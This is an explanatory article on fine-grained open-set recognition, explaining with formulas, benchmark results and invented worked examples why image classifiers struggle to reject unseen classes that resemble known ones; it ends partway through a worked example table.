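# Fine-grained open-set recognition: why similar unseen classes are harder to reject than unrelated images

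## What does it mean to reject an unseen class?

In open-set recognition, an image classifier must identify the classes it learned in training and reject images of any other class. An ordinary classifier cannot reject an image, because it assigns every image to one of the classes it learned from labelled examples. If it learned 100 bird species, it will give a photograph of a 101st species one of those 100 names, and it will do the same with a photograph of a car.

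Neither the car nor the 101st species is on the list, but the car is usually much easier for a classifier to reject. Fine-grained open-set recognition deals with the harder case, where the unseen classes are the same kind of thing as the known ones, such as new bird species for a bird classifier or new aircraft variants for an aircraft classifier.

In 2013, *Toward Open Set Recognition*, by Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, gave the task its first formal definition. Until then, almost all experiments in the field had used closed sets, in which every test class also appears in training. One of the paper's examples is a biologist who wants to recognise a single species of fish. She can collect pictures of that species, but not a fair sample of everything else the camera might record. The standard classifiers of the time added to the problem because they separated classes with a plane and assigned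 everything on one side to the class of interest, however far it lay from any training example. Scheirer and colleagues used the term open space risk for the share of the space assigned to a known class that lies far from known examples. They defined the task as finding a classifier that keeps this risk low while also making few errors on the training data.

They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

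$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times |\text{training classes}|}{|\text{testing classes}| + |\text{target classes}|}}$$

The target classes are those the system has to name. If a classifier learns 100 bird species and must name those 100 in a test with 200 classes, the openness is about 18%. That figure is the same whether the other 100 classes are birds or furniture, because the formula uses only the number of classes, not their appearance.

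Later work mostly uses a simpler notation, which Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, set out. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of known classes and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of unseen classes, with no class in both. Every training image carries a label from $\mathcal{C}$. Test images may come from $\mathcal{C}$ or $\mathcal{U}$. For each test image $x$ the classifier returns a probability $p_k(x)$ for every known class $k$, together with an acceptance score $S(x)$, which should be high if the image belongs to any known class at all. A threshold $\theta$ turns the score into a decision:

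$$\text{answer}(x) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{k \in \mathcal{C}} \, p_k(x) & \text{if } S(x) \ge \theta \\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system can fail by rejecting an image from a known class, accepting an image from an unseen class, or accepting an image from a known class but assigning it to the wrong one. It does not have to identify what a rejected image shows.

### Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection

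The neighbouring field of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is concerned with detecting test inputs that depart from the distribution of the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of both fields, describes two ways this can happen. In semantic shift the classes change, and the images change with them, while in covariate shift the classes stay the same but the images change in style, sensor or setting. A pencil sketch of a robin is a covariate shift for a classifier that learned robins from photographs.

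The right response to the sketch depends on the task. An open-set recogniser should still answer "robin", whereas an OOD detector in the broad sense should flag it. Flagging is sensible in some applications. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification, where a cautious model should predict only on images like those it trained on.

Researchers disagree about how OOD detection differs from open-set recognition. Vaze and colleagues take OOD detection to cover every kind of distribution shift and reserve open-set recognition for new classes. Yang and colleagues reply, in effect, that most OOD research also aims to detect new classes, so the two fields share one problem and differ mainly in their conventions. For example, OOD researchers may train on auxiliary images that belong to no known class, which open-set researchers discourage. The fields also differ in their choice of test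 images. Even when the goal is to detect new classes, the usual OOD test sets often include a covariate shift as well, so it is hard to tell whether a high score comes from detecting the new classes or the shift.

### From an image to an acceptance score

A neural network classifies an image in stages. Its layers convert the grid of pixels into a list of numbers, the feature vector $\Phi(x)$, which summarises the image. The final layer holds a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ of the same length for each known class. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products gives the class's raw score, or logit:

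$$z_k(x) = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \Phi(x)$$

Many networks also add a constant for each class. A logit is large if the feature vector points in the same direction as the class's weights and if the feature vector is long. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities always sum to 100% over the known classes, which leaves nothing for "none of these". Any rejection rule therefore has to rely on indirect signs in them that an image is unfamiliar.

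The oldest rule for deep networks uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_{k \in \mathcal{C}} \, p_k(x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned against treating a classifier's top probability as a measure of real confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it assigned the noise an average top probability of 91%. Most genuine digits received even higher values, and rejection depends on this ordering.

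The maximum logit score (MLS) skips the last step and uses the largest raw score:

$$S_{\text{MLS}}(x) = \max_{k \in \mathcal{C}} \, z_k(x)$$

It goes back to Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, who called it MaxLogit. Their argument starts from classifiers with many similar classes. Such a classifier may spread its probability over several lookalikes, which pulls down the MSP of a perfectly familiar image. Suppose that a network with three known species gives a known bird the logits 12, 12 and 1, because two of the species are hard to tell apart, and gives an image of an unseen class the logits 5, 1 and 0. The known bird has an MSP of 50% and the unseen image one of about 98%, so MSP ranks them the wrong way round. MLS gives 12 against 5 and ranks them correctly. (The logits are invented, and one could as easily invent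 a case that favours MSP.)

Vaze and colleagues add that softmax discards much of the information in the length of the feature vector. This length can help distinguish unseen classes from learned ones. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) measured an average length of about 95 for the handwritten digits their network had learned and about 32 for Devanagari characters, which were new to it.

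The choice of score matters much more in some tests than in others. Hendrycks and colleagues compared MSP and MLS by AUROC, the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one. With ten known classes, MLS improved on MSP by 0.14 percentage points. With 365 known types of scene, it raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of this larger gain came from artificial inputs. AUROC rose from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of scene types outside the 365. However, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that a softmax score computed after dividing the logits by an adjustable temperature generally separates known from unknown images better than the maximum logit does.

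### Where the unseen images come from

Researchers in OOD detection usually train on one whole dataset and take the unknowns from another. The known classes often come from CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The unknowns can then come from SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street, or LSUN, which contains scenes. Because the training set stays intact, researchers can test existing classifiers without retraining them.

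Drawing the unknown images from a second dataset also needs care, because the two datasets may share classes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, a shared suite of benchmarks, removed 1,207 images from one source of unknowns because they showed CIFAR-10 classes. Datasets also differ in framing, resolution and background, and a detector may do well on the test by responding to these differences without identifying which classes are new.

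Open-set researchers usually divide the classes of a single dataset instead. Vaze and colleagues describe the standard versions. In one, researchers train a classifier on six CIFAR-10 classes, treat the remaining four as unseen, and average the result over five such divisions. In the hardest, they train on 20 of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and treat the other 180 as unseen. Drawing known and unseen images from the same source removes most of the incidental differences between them. The drawbacks are that the training set is smaller and non-standard, and that each division needs a new classifier.

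Held-out classes are not necessarily similar to the known ones. If trucks are a known class, a random split of CIFAR-10 may hold out automobiles, which resemble trucks, or frogs, which do not. Some tests also combine elements of the two methods. In CIFAR+10, the model trains on four classes from CIFAR-10, and the ten unseen classes come from a related dataset, CIFAR-100.

OOD researchers use the words "near" and "far" to describe how difficult a test is, but the meaning of these words has changed. *OpenOOD* calls a dataset near if it differs from the training data only in its classes, and far if it also has an obviously different style. By this rule, pictures of clothing are near to handwritten digits because both have a similar plain background. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) considers content as well as style. It counts CIFAR-100 as near to CIFAR-10 because both show specific objects, and counts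 digits, textures and scenes as far. It finds this line hard to draw from the labels of ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), ImageNet's test sets are now sorted by how difficult they are to detect. When test sets are sorted this way, a gap between near and far scores is partly a product of the definition, so it isn't independent evidence that similarity causes the difficulty.

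A cleaner comparison tests the same classifier on both near and far unknowns. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) trains a classifier on 40 of CIFAR-100's classes and uses the other 60 as near unknowns. The far unknowns are scenes, house numbers, textures and random noise.

Even the near groups in these tests are fairly coarse. A bottle counts as near to CIFAR-10's cats and trucks. In a fine-grained dataset, every class is a variant of one everyday category, such as birds or cars. Vaze and colleagues describe these classes as differing along a single axis of semantic variation, such as bird species. A classifier trained on 100 species has had a reasonable chance to learn which features separate one species from another. One trained only on aeroplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks has much less information for deciding whether a bee belongs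 to a new class. Vaze and colleagues' Semantic Shift Benchmark builds on this idea, with unseen birds, cars and aircraft graded by similarity to the known ones.

### Measuring rejection

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of known images the system accepts against the share of images from unseen classes it accepts, at every possible threshold. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen image from an unseen class. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and one that guesses reaches 50%. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so detectors can be compared even if one's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from −20 to 40.

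A working system needs a fixed threshold, and its designers normally have only known images to choose it with. A common choice is the threshold at which the system accepts 95% of known images. TNR95, the true negative rate at that threshold, is the share of unseen images the system rejects. Many papers instead report FPR95, the share it wrongly accepts, which is 100% minus TNR95.

An invented example shows how far these measures can differ. Suppose a bird classifier's acceptance scores are normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 2. The mean score is 10 for known birds, 8 for similar unseen species, and 4 for unrelated images such as cars.

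| Unknowns in the test | Mean score | AUROC | TNR95 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images | 4 | 98% | 91% | 9% |
| Similar unseen classes | 8 | 76% | 26% | 74% |

The AUROC is the probability that a random known score exceeds a random unknown one. The difference between the two scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83. For unrelated images, the mean difference is 6, which is 2.12 standard deviations above zero, so the AUROC is 98%. For similar species, the mean is only 2, or 0.71 standard deviations above zero, so the AUROC is 76%. The threshold that accepts 95% of known birds is $10 - 1.645 \times 2 = 6.71$. About 91% of the unrelated images score below it, but only 26% of the similar species do.

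The numbers are illustrative, and real scores need not be normally distributed. Both rows use the same classifier and threshold, and only the unknowns differ. With an AUROC of 76%, the system gives a wrong name to roughly three out of four birds of unseen species at the usual threshold, so the AUROC alone may make its performance sound tolerable. Similar classes score so close to known ones because of what the network's features capture.

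Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve. It is calculated by ranking all test images by how strongly the detector marks them as unseen. At each image that really is unseen, precision is the share of unseen images among those listed so far. Average precision is the mean of these values. The known images can instead be the target, with the ranking reversed, and this choice affects the result. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of scenes and found an area under the precision-recall curve, essentially the same quantity as average precision, of 89% with the known images as the target and 97% with the unknown ones. The AUROC was 95% either way. Part of the reason is that average precision depends on the proportions of known and unseen images in the test, while AUROC does not.

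None of these measures registers whether an accepted bird receives the right name. The open-set classification rate (OSCR), which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, puts naming and rejection on one curve. For each threshold it compares the correct classification rate (CCR) with the false positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known images with the right label and } S(x) \ge \theta}{\text{all known images}}$$

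$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unseen images with } S(x) \ge \theta}{\text{all unseen images}}$$

At the lowest threshold the system accepts every image, so the CCR equals the closed-set accuracy, the share of known images labeled correctly when the system can't reject any. Raising the threshold lowers both the CCR and the share of unknowns accepted. Dhamija and colleagues report this trade-off for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, with images of house numbers as the unknowns. The classifier labeled 65% of known images correctly while accepting 10% of the unknowns, 46% while accepting 1%, and 19% while accepting one in 10,000.

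Many papers summarize the OSCR curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a random known image receives the right label and scores higher than a random unseen one. If the invented bird classifier labels 90% of known birds correctly regardless of score, the area is about 88% with unrelated images and 68% with similar species. The area and AUROC can rank methods differently. When Vaze and colleagues switched from MSP to MLS on a simple TinyImageNet classifier, AUROC rose from 68.9% to 69.6%, while the area under the OSCR curve fell from 51.4% to 50.7%.

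Sometimes the area does not exist. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) points out that some methods assign so many images a probability of practically 1 that no threshold yields a low false positive rate, so the curve ends before reaching low rates. *GHOST* (2025), which proposes its own rejection method, objects more generally that any area averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. The paper therefore also reports the false positive rate at the point where the CCR has fallen to 95% of closed-set accuracy. For the invented bird classifier, this is the same threshold of 6.71, at which it accepts 9% of the unrelated images and 74% of those of similar species.

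## How much harder are similar unseen classes than unrelated images?

Tests on real classifiers show gaps about as large as the one in the invented bird example. Most of the evidence comes from three studies, two from 2021 and one from 2024, which chose their unseen classes in different ways. One 2021 study held out classes at random and compared them with images from other datasets. The other graded held-out classes by how closely they resembled known ones, and the 2024 study measured how far unseen species were from known ones on the tree of life.

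### Random held-out classes against other datasets

Earlier researchers had noticed that fine-grained novelties are hard to detect, but their experiments were small or flawed. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) describes one study whose classifiers were trained on 7 to 11 classes and tested on a single new one. Another study used labelled ImageNet images for training and then tested on birds and dogs, which ImageNet also contains.

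Zhang and colleagues built four larger tests from public datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and North American birds. In each dataset, they randomly chose most of the classes as known and left the rest out of training. The aircraft classifier was trained on 90 variants and had to reject 10 new ones, while the bird classifier was trained on 200 classes and had to reject 55. They made three random splits per dataset because a single split might be unusually easy or hard. For unrelated images, they used the other three datasets, so the bird classifier also had to reject aircraft, cars and butterflies.

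They designed these tests partly to evaluate their own training method, but they first tested seven existing methods. Three of these, including MSP, compute a score from the outputs of an ordinary classifier. Another three use forms of outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to have low confidence on extra images that belong to no known class. The seventh changes the training objective without using extra images. Every method used a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet.

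The table gives the MSP results, averaged over the three divisions of each dataset.

| Dataset | Known / held-out classes | TNR95, unrelated images | TNR95, held-out classes | AUROC, unrelated images | AUROC, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 90 / 10 | 71% | 21% | 95% | 81% |
| Cars | 150 / 46 | 87% | 56% | 98% | 90% |
| Butterflies | 150 / 50 | 88% | 33% | 98% | 80% |
| Birds | 200 / 55 | 69% | 22% | 93% | 77% |

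A detector that guessed at random would reject 5% of unseen images at this threshold. The bird classifier does better than that on new birds, but it still gives almost four out of five of them the name of a known species. Its scores on held-out birds are also close to those for similar species in the invented example. Zhang and colleagues report both measures because a high TNR95 is much harder to reach than a high AUROC, so it shows differences between detectors more clearly.

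The other methods follow the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that most methods reject more than about 80% of unrelated images, but every method rejects fewer than 30% of the held-out classes on three of the four datasets. These figures are approximate and cover one division per dataset. Across all divisions, the best result from any of the seven methods was 31% on held-out aircraft, 39% on butterflies and 24% on birds. Cars were the exception, with results between 40% and 59%.

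The results for outlier exposure suggest that the gap does not only reflect the weakness of MSP, the oldest of these methods. The auxiliary images came from a large collection gathered through web searches, after some 491,000 images related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds had been removed. Training on these images raised the bird classifier's rejection rate for unrelated images from 69% to 98%, while its rate for held-out birds slipped from 22% to 21%. On the other three datasets, outlier exposure also raised the TNR95 on unrelated images by 5 to 28 percentage points and lowered it on held-out classes by 1 to 4.

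How much harder similar classes are to reject depends on the method. With MSP, the bird classifier wrongly accepted held-out birds about two and a half times as often as unrelated images. With outlier exposure, it accepted them about 40 times as often, because it accepted far fewer unrelated images while its error rate on held-out birds hardly changed.

Two features of the experiment make its exact figures less certain. The unrelated images come from other datasets, so a classifier may reject some of them because of incidental differences between datasets. Results also vary with the random draw of held-out classes, especially when there are few of them. On aircraft, MSP rejected 30% of held-out images in one division and 16% in another. Each figure comes from only ten variants and about 330 images, so a few lookalikes can shift it considerably. The main finding still holds because the gap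 appears in all twelve divisions and is usually far larger than the variation between draws.

### The chance that a relative is in the training set

Zhang and colleagues drew difficult classes without looking for them. This is partly because, when a dataset consists of many variants of one thing, a class held out at random usually has a similar class in the training set.

Suppose that a dataset contains 200 bird species, of which a classifier learns 100 picked at random, and that one of the held-out species has three close relatives among the other 199. For the classifier to have learned none of these relatives, all three must be among the 99 other held-out species. The probability of this is

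$$\frac{99}{199} \times \frac{98}{198} \times \frac{97}{197} \approx 12\%$$

which leaves a chance of about 88% that the classifier has learned at least one of them. More generally, if a dataset has $N$ classes, $K$ of them known, and a held-out class has $r$ close relatives, then

$$P(\text{at least one relative is known}) = 1 - \binom{N-1-r}{K} \bigg/ \binom{N-1}{K}$$

The result depends heavily on how many classes the researchers hold out. The first row below matches the TinyImageNet test and the last matches Zhang and colleagues' bird test, but the numbers of relatives are invented.

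| Known classes | One close relative | Three close relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 200 | 10% | 27% |
| 100 of 200 | 50% | 88% |
| 200 of 255 | 79% | 99% |

Images from an unrelated dataset normally have no similar class among the known ones. For example, a classifier trained on bird species has no known class that resembles a hatchback, regardless of how many species it learns or which ones are selected as known.

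The calculation treats species as either close relatives or not, but resemblance comes in degrees. It also doesn't show whether a classifier will confuse a new species with the relative it knows. The number of relatives also varies widely in real datasets. One bird may belong to a large group of small brown species that even experienced birdwatchers mix up, while another may look like nothing else in the collection. An average over random held-out classes combines both kinds, so researchers have to separate them to measure how much resemblance itself matters.

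### Grading unseen classes by similarity

In the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), Vaze and colleagues split one dataset each of birds, cars and aircraft into known and unseen classes, then sorted the unseen classes into easy, medium and hard groups by their similarity to the known ones. Even the easy unseen classes in these three datasets come from the same domain as the known classes, so the bird test, for example, compares less similar birds with more similar ones and includes no unrelated images.

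The bird set uses Caltech-UCSD Birds, a dataset of 200 species whose images carry labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Images of one species do not all show the same attributes, because birds differ by age and sex and may be partly hidden. Vaze and colleagues therefore describe each species $i$ by a vector $\mathbf{m}_i$ that records how often each attribute appears in its images. The similarity of two species is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

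$$s(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{m}_i \cdot \mathbf{m}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{m}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{m}_j \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two species show the attributes in the same proportions, and 0 means that they share none. In an invented example with three attributes, a known species has frequencies of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. A new species with frequencies of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9 has a similarity of 0.99 to it, while one with 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 has a similarity of 0.30.

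The difficulty of an unseen species $u$ is its similarity to whichever known species it most resembles:

$$h(u) = \max_{k \in \mathcal{C}} \, s(u,k)$$

One lookalike among the 100 known species is thus enough to make an unseen species hard to reject. Vaze and colleagues also sampled a million ways of picking the known species and kept the one that produced the most difficult unseen groups. The bird results therefore come from a deliberately severe test, and a random split of the same dataset would probably be easier.

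The aircraft dataset has no attributes of this kind, but its labels form a tree with three levels: manufacturer, family and variant. The classifier predicts the variant. An unseen variant is hard if a known variant belongs to the same family, as when the A330-200 is known and the A330-300 is not. It is medium if a known variant shares its manufacturer but none shares its family, and easy if no known variant shares either.

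For cars, Vaze and colleagues used the class names, which give the make, model, body type and year. A hard class has the same make, model and type as a known class but a different year. A medium class shares the make and model, and an easy class shares only the make. Vaze and colleagues merged the medium and hard groups because both were about equally similar to the known classes. They call the car groups the most difficult to define, since the names may not match what the cars look like.

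These rules also make "easy" mean different things in different datasets. An easy car class comes from a maker whose other cars appear in the training data, whereas an easy aircraft class comes from a manufacturer with no aircraft in the training data. Scores for easy classes are therefore not strictly comparable across datasets.

The fourth set covers general objects. Its known classes are the 1,000 in the standard version of ImageNet, and the unseen ones come from a larger version with about 11,000. The classes of ImageNet sit in a tree based on WordNet, a database of word meanings, in which an elephant is a mammal, a mammal is a vertebrate, and so on. For every candidate class, Vaze and colleagues added up its path distances $d$ through the tree to all the known classes:

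$$D(u) = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{C}} d(u,k)$$

They then ranked the candidates by this total and selected 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard classes. *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, a separate paper on these ImageNet splits, presents them as a way to study new classes separately from other kinds of shift.

Unlike the rule for birds, the total distance to 1,000 known classes barely changes if one of them is a close relative. If a typical path has 12 steps, the total is about 12,000, and replacing one 12-step path with a 2-step path lowers it by only 10. An "easy" ImageNet class can therefore have a very similar class among the known ones, as long as it is far from most of the others.

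### How much the harder groups lower the score

Vaze and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier with the maximum logit score (MLS) on all four sets. They started the bird, car and aircraft networks from one trained without labels on photographs of places, rather than one trained on ImageNet, which contains some of the same classes. In the results below, the hard column combines the medium and hard groups.

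| Known classes | Unseen classes, easy / hard | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 birds | 32 / 68 | 88.3% | 79.3% | 9.0 |
| 98 cars | 76 / 22 | 94.0% | 82.2% | 11.8 |
| 50 aircraft | 20 / 30 | 90.7% | 82.3% | 8.4 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 78.7% | 72.8% | 5.9 |

The car scores come from *Open-Set Recognition on SCars Semantic Shift Benchmark (Easy)* and *Open-Set Recognition on SCars Semantic Shift Benchmark (Hard)*, two pages on Wizwand, a site that collects published results. The pages' accuracy and OSCR figures match those of Vaze and colleagues.

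In every set, the same classifier and scoring rule do worse on the unseen classes that more closely resemble the known ones. Vaze and colleagues also found this drop when they ran the test with ARPL instead of MLS. ARPL is a specialised open-set method that learns, for each known class, a point that represents everything outside that class. Its AUROC fell by 8.0 points on birds, 9.3 on aircraft and 5.3 on ImageNet. The number of unseen classes matters far less than their similarity to the known ones. Raising the number of randomly chosen unseen ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

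The hard column includes medium classes, so it understates how hard the closest lookalikes are to reject. Vaze and colleagues report average precision for each group separately, with unseen images as the target. For birds, MLS scores 67.1% on the easy group, 58.2% on medium and 47.2% on hard. These scores are comparable because average precision depends on the share of unseen images in the test, and each group makes up about a quarter of the total once the known birds are added. Random guessing would score about 25%.

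The decline is steeper for aircraft, from 69.2% to 58.2% to 39.6%. Part of it is unrelated to resemblance, because the share of unseen images also falls, from 29% in the easy test to 21% in the hard one. Adjusting for this would reduce the decline somewhat but probably not eliminate it, since AUROC doesn't depend on that share and also falls.

The drop on ImageNet is the smallest of the four. This may be because total path distance is a cruder measure than similarity to the nearest known class, so both ImageNet groups mix near and distant classes. Or distances between word meanings may correspond only loosely to how things look. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and the smaller drop is not good evidence that resemblance matters less for general objects.

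The groups may also help explain why cars were the exception in Zhang and colleagues' results. Both studies used the same dataset of 196 car classes. Even though Vaze and colleagues looked for pairs with the same make and model, only 22 of their 98 unseen classes were in the hard group. If few car classes in the dataset closely resemble another, a random selection of held-out classes will be mostly easy ones. Neither team tested this.

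Comparing results across the two studies is risky. MLS reached an AUROC of 79.3% on the SSB's hard birds, while MSP reached 77% on Zhang and colleagues' randomly chosen birds. This doesn't show that the random birds were harder, because the studies used different bird datasets, scoring methods, image sizes and pretraining. Comparisons within a study, where the same classifier is tested on several kinds of unseen image, are more reliable.

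### From a known genus to plants and fungi

The SSB compares groups of birds with one another, and Zhang and colleagues compare birds with cars and aircraft. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) covers the range between these extremes with a single classifier. Its benchmark, iNat2021-OSR, uses photographs that the public uploaded to iNaturalist, a platform for recording wildlife. The underlying dataset has 2.7 million images of 10,000 species, each with a place in the biological taxonomy.

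Lang and colleagues built one version of their benchmark around birds and another around insects. They measure how new a species is by its hop distance, the number of levels up the taxonomy to the first group that also contains a species the classifier was trained on. If the classifier was trained on other species in a bird's genus, the bird is one hop away. If it was trained on none in the genus but some in the family, the bird is two hops away.

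| Hops | Lowest group shared with a known species | Unseen species, bird version | Unseen species, insect version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genus | 297 | 505 |
| 2 | Family | 180 | 333 |
| 3 | Order | 170 | 99 |
| 4 | Class (birds or insects) | 94 | 88 |
| 5 | Phylum | 930 | 226 |
| 6 | Kingdom (animals) | 2,972 | 2,636 |
| 7 | Domain | 4,607 | 4,587 |

For the bird classifier, species up to four hops away are other birds. At five hops they are relatives such as mammals, at six they are more distant animals, and at seven they are plants and fungi. The scale runs from similar unseen classes to unrelated images within one dataset. All the photographs come from the same platform, so differences between collections cannot explain these results, though they might explain those of Zhang and colleagues.

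The dataset's size also let Lang and colleagues train every network from scratch, on about 210,000 images of 745 bird species or 399,000 images of 1,501 insect species. This ensured that no network had already trained on the unseen species. Researchers using smaller fine-grained datasets have to start with a network already trained on other images, which may include the supposedly unseen classes.

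At one hop, MLS reached an AUROC of 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects, averaged over five training runs. Combining five networks into an ensemble raised these figures to 70.1% and 78.0%. An AUROC of 68.0% means that a bird of a known species scores higher than one of a new species in a known genus only about two times in three. If the scores followed normal distributions of equal spread, as in the invented example, this AUROC would correspond to a TNR95 of about 16%, and the system would give roughly five out of six birds of the new species the name of a known species.

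AUROC generally rises as the distance grows, and Lang and colleagues find a large gap between the two ends of the scale. They compared MLS with two quite different scores, one based on how much the members of an ensemble disagree and the other on how far an image lies from the nearest training image. All three scores follow the same general trend, so it is not specific to logit-based scores.

Lang and colleagues also trained bird classifiers on coarser labels and tested each at the matching distance. The genus classifier had an AUROC of 76.0% at two hops, the family classifier 77.4% at three, and the order classifier 73.2% at four. The species classifier scored higher than each of them at the same distance, so these figures are lower bounds on its scores. Its AUROC therefore rises by at least 8 points between one hop (a new species in a known genus) and two (a new genus in a known family).

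Unseen species that share a genus with a known one are therefore unusually hard to reject. The same classifier's average score can depend a good deal on how many such species a benchmark includes. In the bird version of iNat2021-OSR, 297 of the 741 unseen species are one hop from a known species.

The one-hop bird score is lower than any the SSB reports for birds, but the reason is unclear because the two studies differ in several ways that could each lower the score. The networks in the one-hop test were trained from scratch, had to distinguish more than seven times as many species, and named only 67.4% of known birds correctly, compared with 86.2% in the SSB. Belonging to a known genus may also be a stricter standard of similarity than the SSB's attributes.

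Hop distance only approximates visual resemblance, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. Two species in one genus may look quite different, and two in separate families may look alike. The one-hop group may therefore include some easy species, and the more distant groups some hard ones, which would tend to shrink the measured gap.

Later work on insects found a similar pattern. *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (2025) evaluated 37 methods in three geographical regions and sorted the unknown species into three groups: new species from the same region as the known ones, new species from elsewhere, and species that are not moths. Species from the same region were harder to detect. The paper notes that they tend to be taxonomically closer to the known species and to look more like them. This matters for monitoring because a camera trap mostly photographs local species.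 *CUBE* (2026), which proposes a method for recognising insects, also reports a separate AUROC for each of the three groups.

### Where greater distance does not help

More distant classes are not always easier to reject. Lang and colleagues found that AUROC drops between six hops and seven, at the far end of their scale. Their bird and insect classifiers were somewhat worse at rejecting plants and fungi than at rejecting other animals, even though birds and insects have far more in common with other animals.

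Lang and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that the backgrounds of the training photographs may be responsible. Birds perch in trees and insects sit on leaves, so the photographs contain a lot of vegetation. A picture of a plant alone may therefore resemble what the networks were trained on, even though no plant was a class. One could test this by training on photographs with the backgrounds masked and checking whether the drop disappears.

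Vaze and colleagues tested classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of 100 everyday object classes, on random Gaussian noise, photographs of house numbers, and images of objects from CIFAR-10. Noise was not always the easiest to reject, even though it resembles the training classes least. The table gives the AUROC for three of the classifiers.

| Classifier and score | Gaussian noise | House numbers | CIFAR-10 objects |
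|---|---|---|---|
| MLS, network trained by Vaze and colleagues | 73.5% | 83.3% | 77.7% |
| MLS, stronger network from other researchers | 78.9% | 88.9% | 83.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 95.7% | 86.9% | 75.7% |

With MLS, both networks score about 4 points lower at detecting noise than at detecting CIFAR-10 objects. A variant of ARPL also does worse on noise (67.6%) than on CIFAR-10 (73.0%). Outlier exposure detects noise better than CIFAR-10 objects, as one would expect, and its largest advantage over MLS is on noise.

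Vaze and colleagues read this as evidence that detecting new classes and detecting other kinds of shift may be separate problems with separate solutions. The result more firmly supports the narrower claim that MLS does not reliably reject inputs a person would find absurd. Even that depends on the classifier and the input, since MLS detected computer-generated blobs well in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests.

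Both exceptions involve images from outside the classifier's domain. Within the domain, the more similar unseen classes are harder to reject in every SSB comparison, and Lang and colleagues report no reversal between one hop and four. Similar unseen classes are therefore reliably hard to reject, while unrelated images are usually easy but can be unexpectedly hard, depending on what the network learned from its training photographs.

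## Why do classifiers accept unseen classes that resemble known ones?

A classifier learns features that distinguish the known species from each other. It accepts a similar unseen species because that species shares most of these features with its known relatives, and the classifier may never have learned the feature that would set it apart.

After each batch of images, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If some known birds have yellow breasts and others don't, a feature that responds to yellow breasts helps raise the logit of the correct species above the rest, so training strengthens that feature.

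Suppose every known species has dark legs. A feature that responds to leg colour then has about the same value for every training image, so it can't help distinguish the known species, and training provides no incentive to learn it. If an unseen species differs from a known one only in having pink legs, the network may give the two almost the same feature vector and therefore almost the same logits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the same lack of incentive in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and expect it to matter most when fine details separate the unseen classes from the known ones.

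### A worked example

Suppose a network has four features and two known species, A and B. The first feature responds to a hooked bill, which both species have. The others respond to a dark cap, a yellow breast and a white wing bar, which A has and B lacks. A value of 1 means the trait is clearly present, −1 means the opposite trait is present, and 0 means there is no evidence either way. The weights are (3, 3, 3, 3) for A and (3, 0, 0, 0) for B. A typical image of B has the features (1, −1, −1, −1), which give a logit of 3 for B and −6 for A, so the network classifies it correctly.

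The table shows four other images. The unseen relative has a hooked bill, a dark cap and a yellow breast, but its wing is mottled, so the last feature is 0.

| Image | Features | Logit for A | Logit for B | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 12 | 3 | 99.99% |
| Species A in poor light | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 7.2 | 1.8 | 99.6% |
| Unseen relative | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 9 | 3 | 99.8% |
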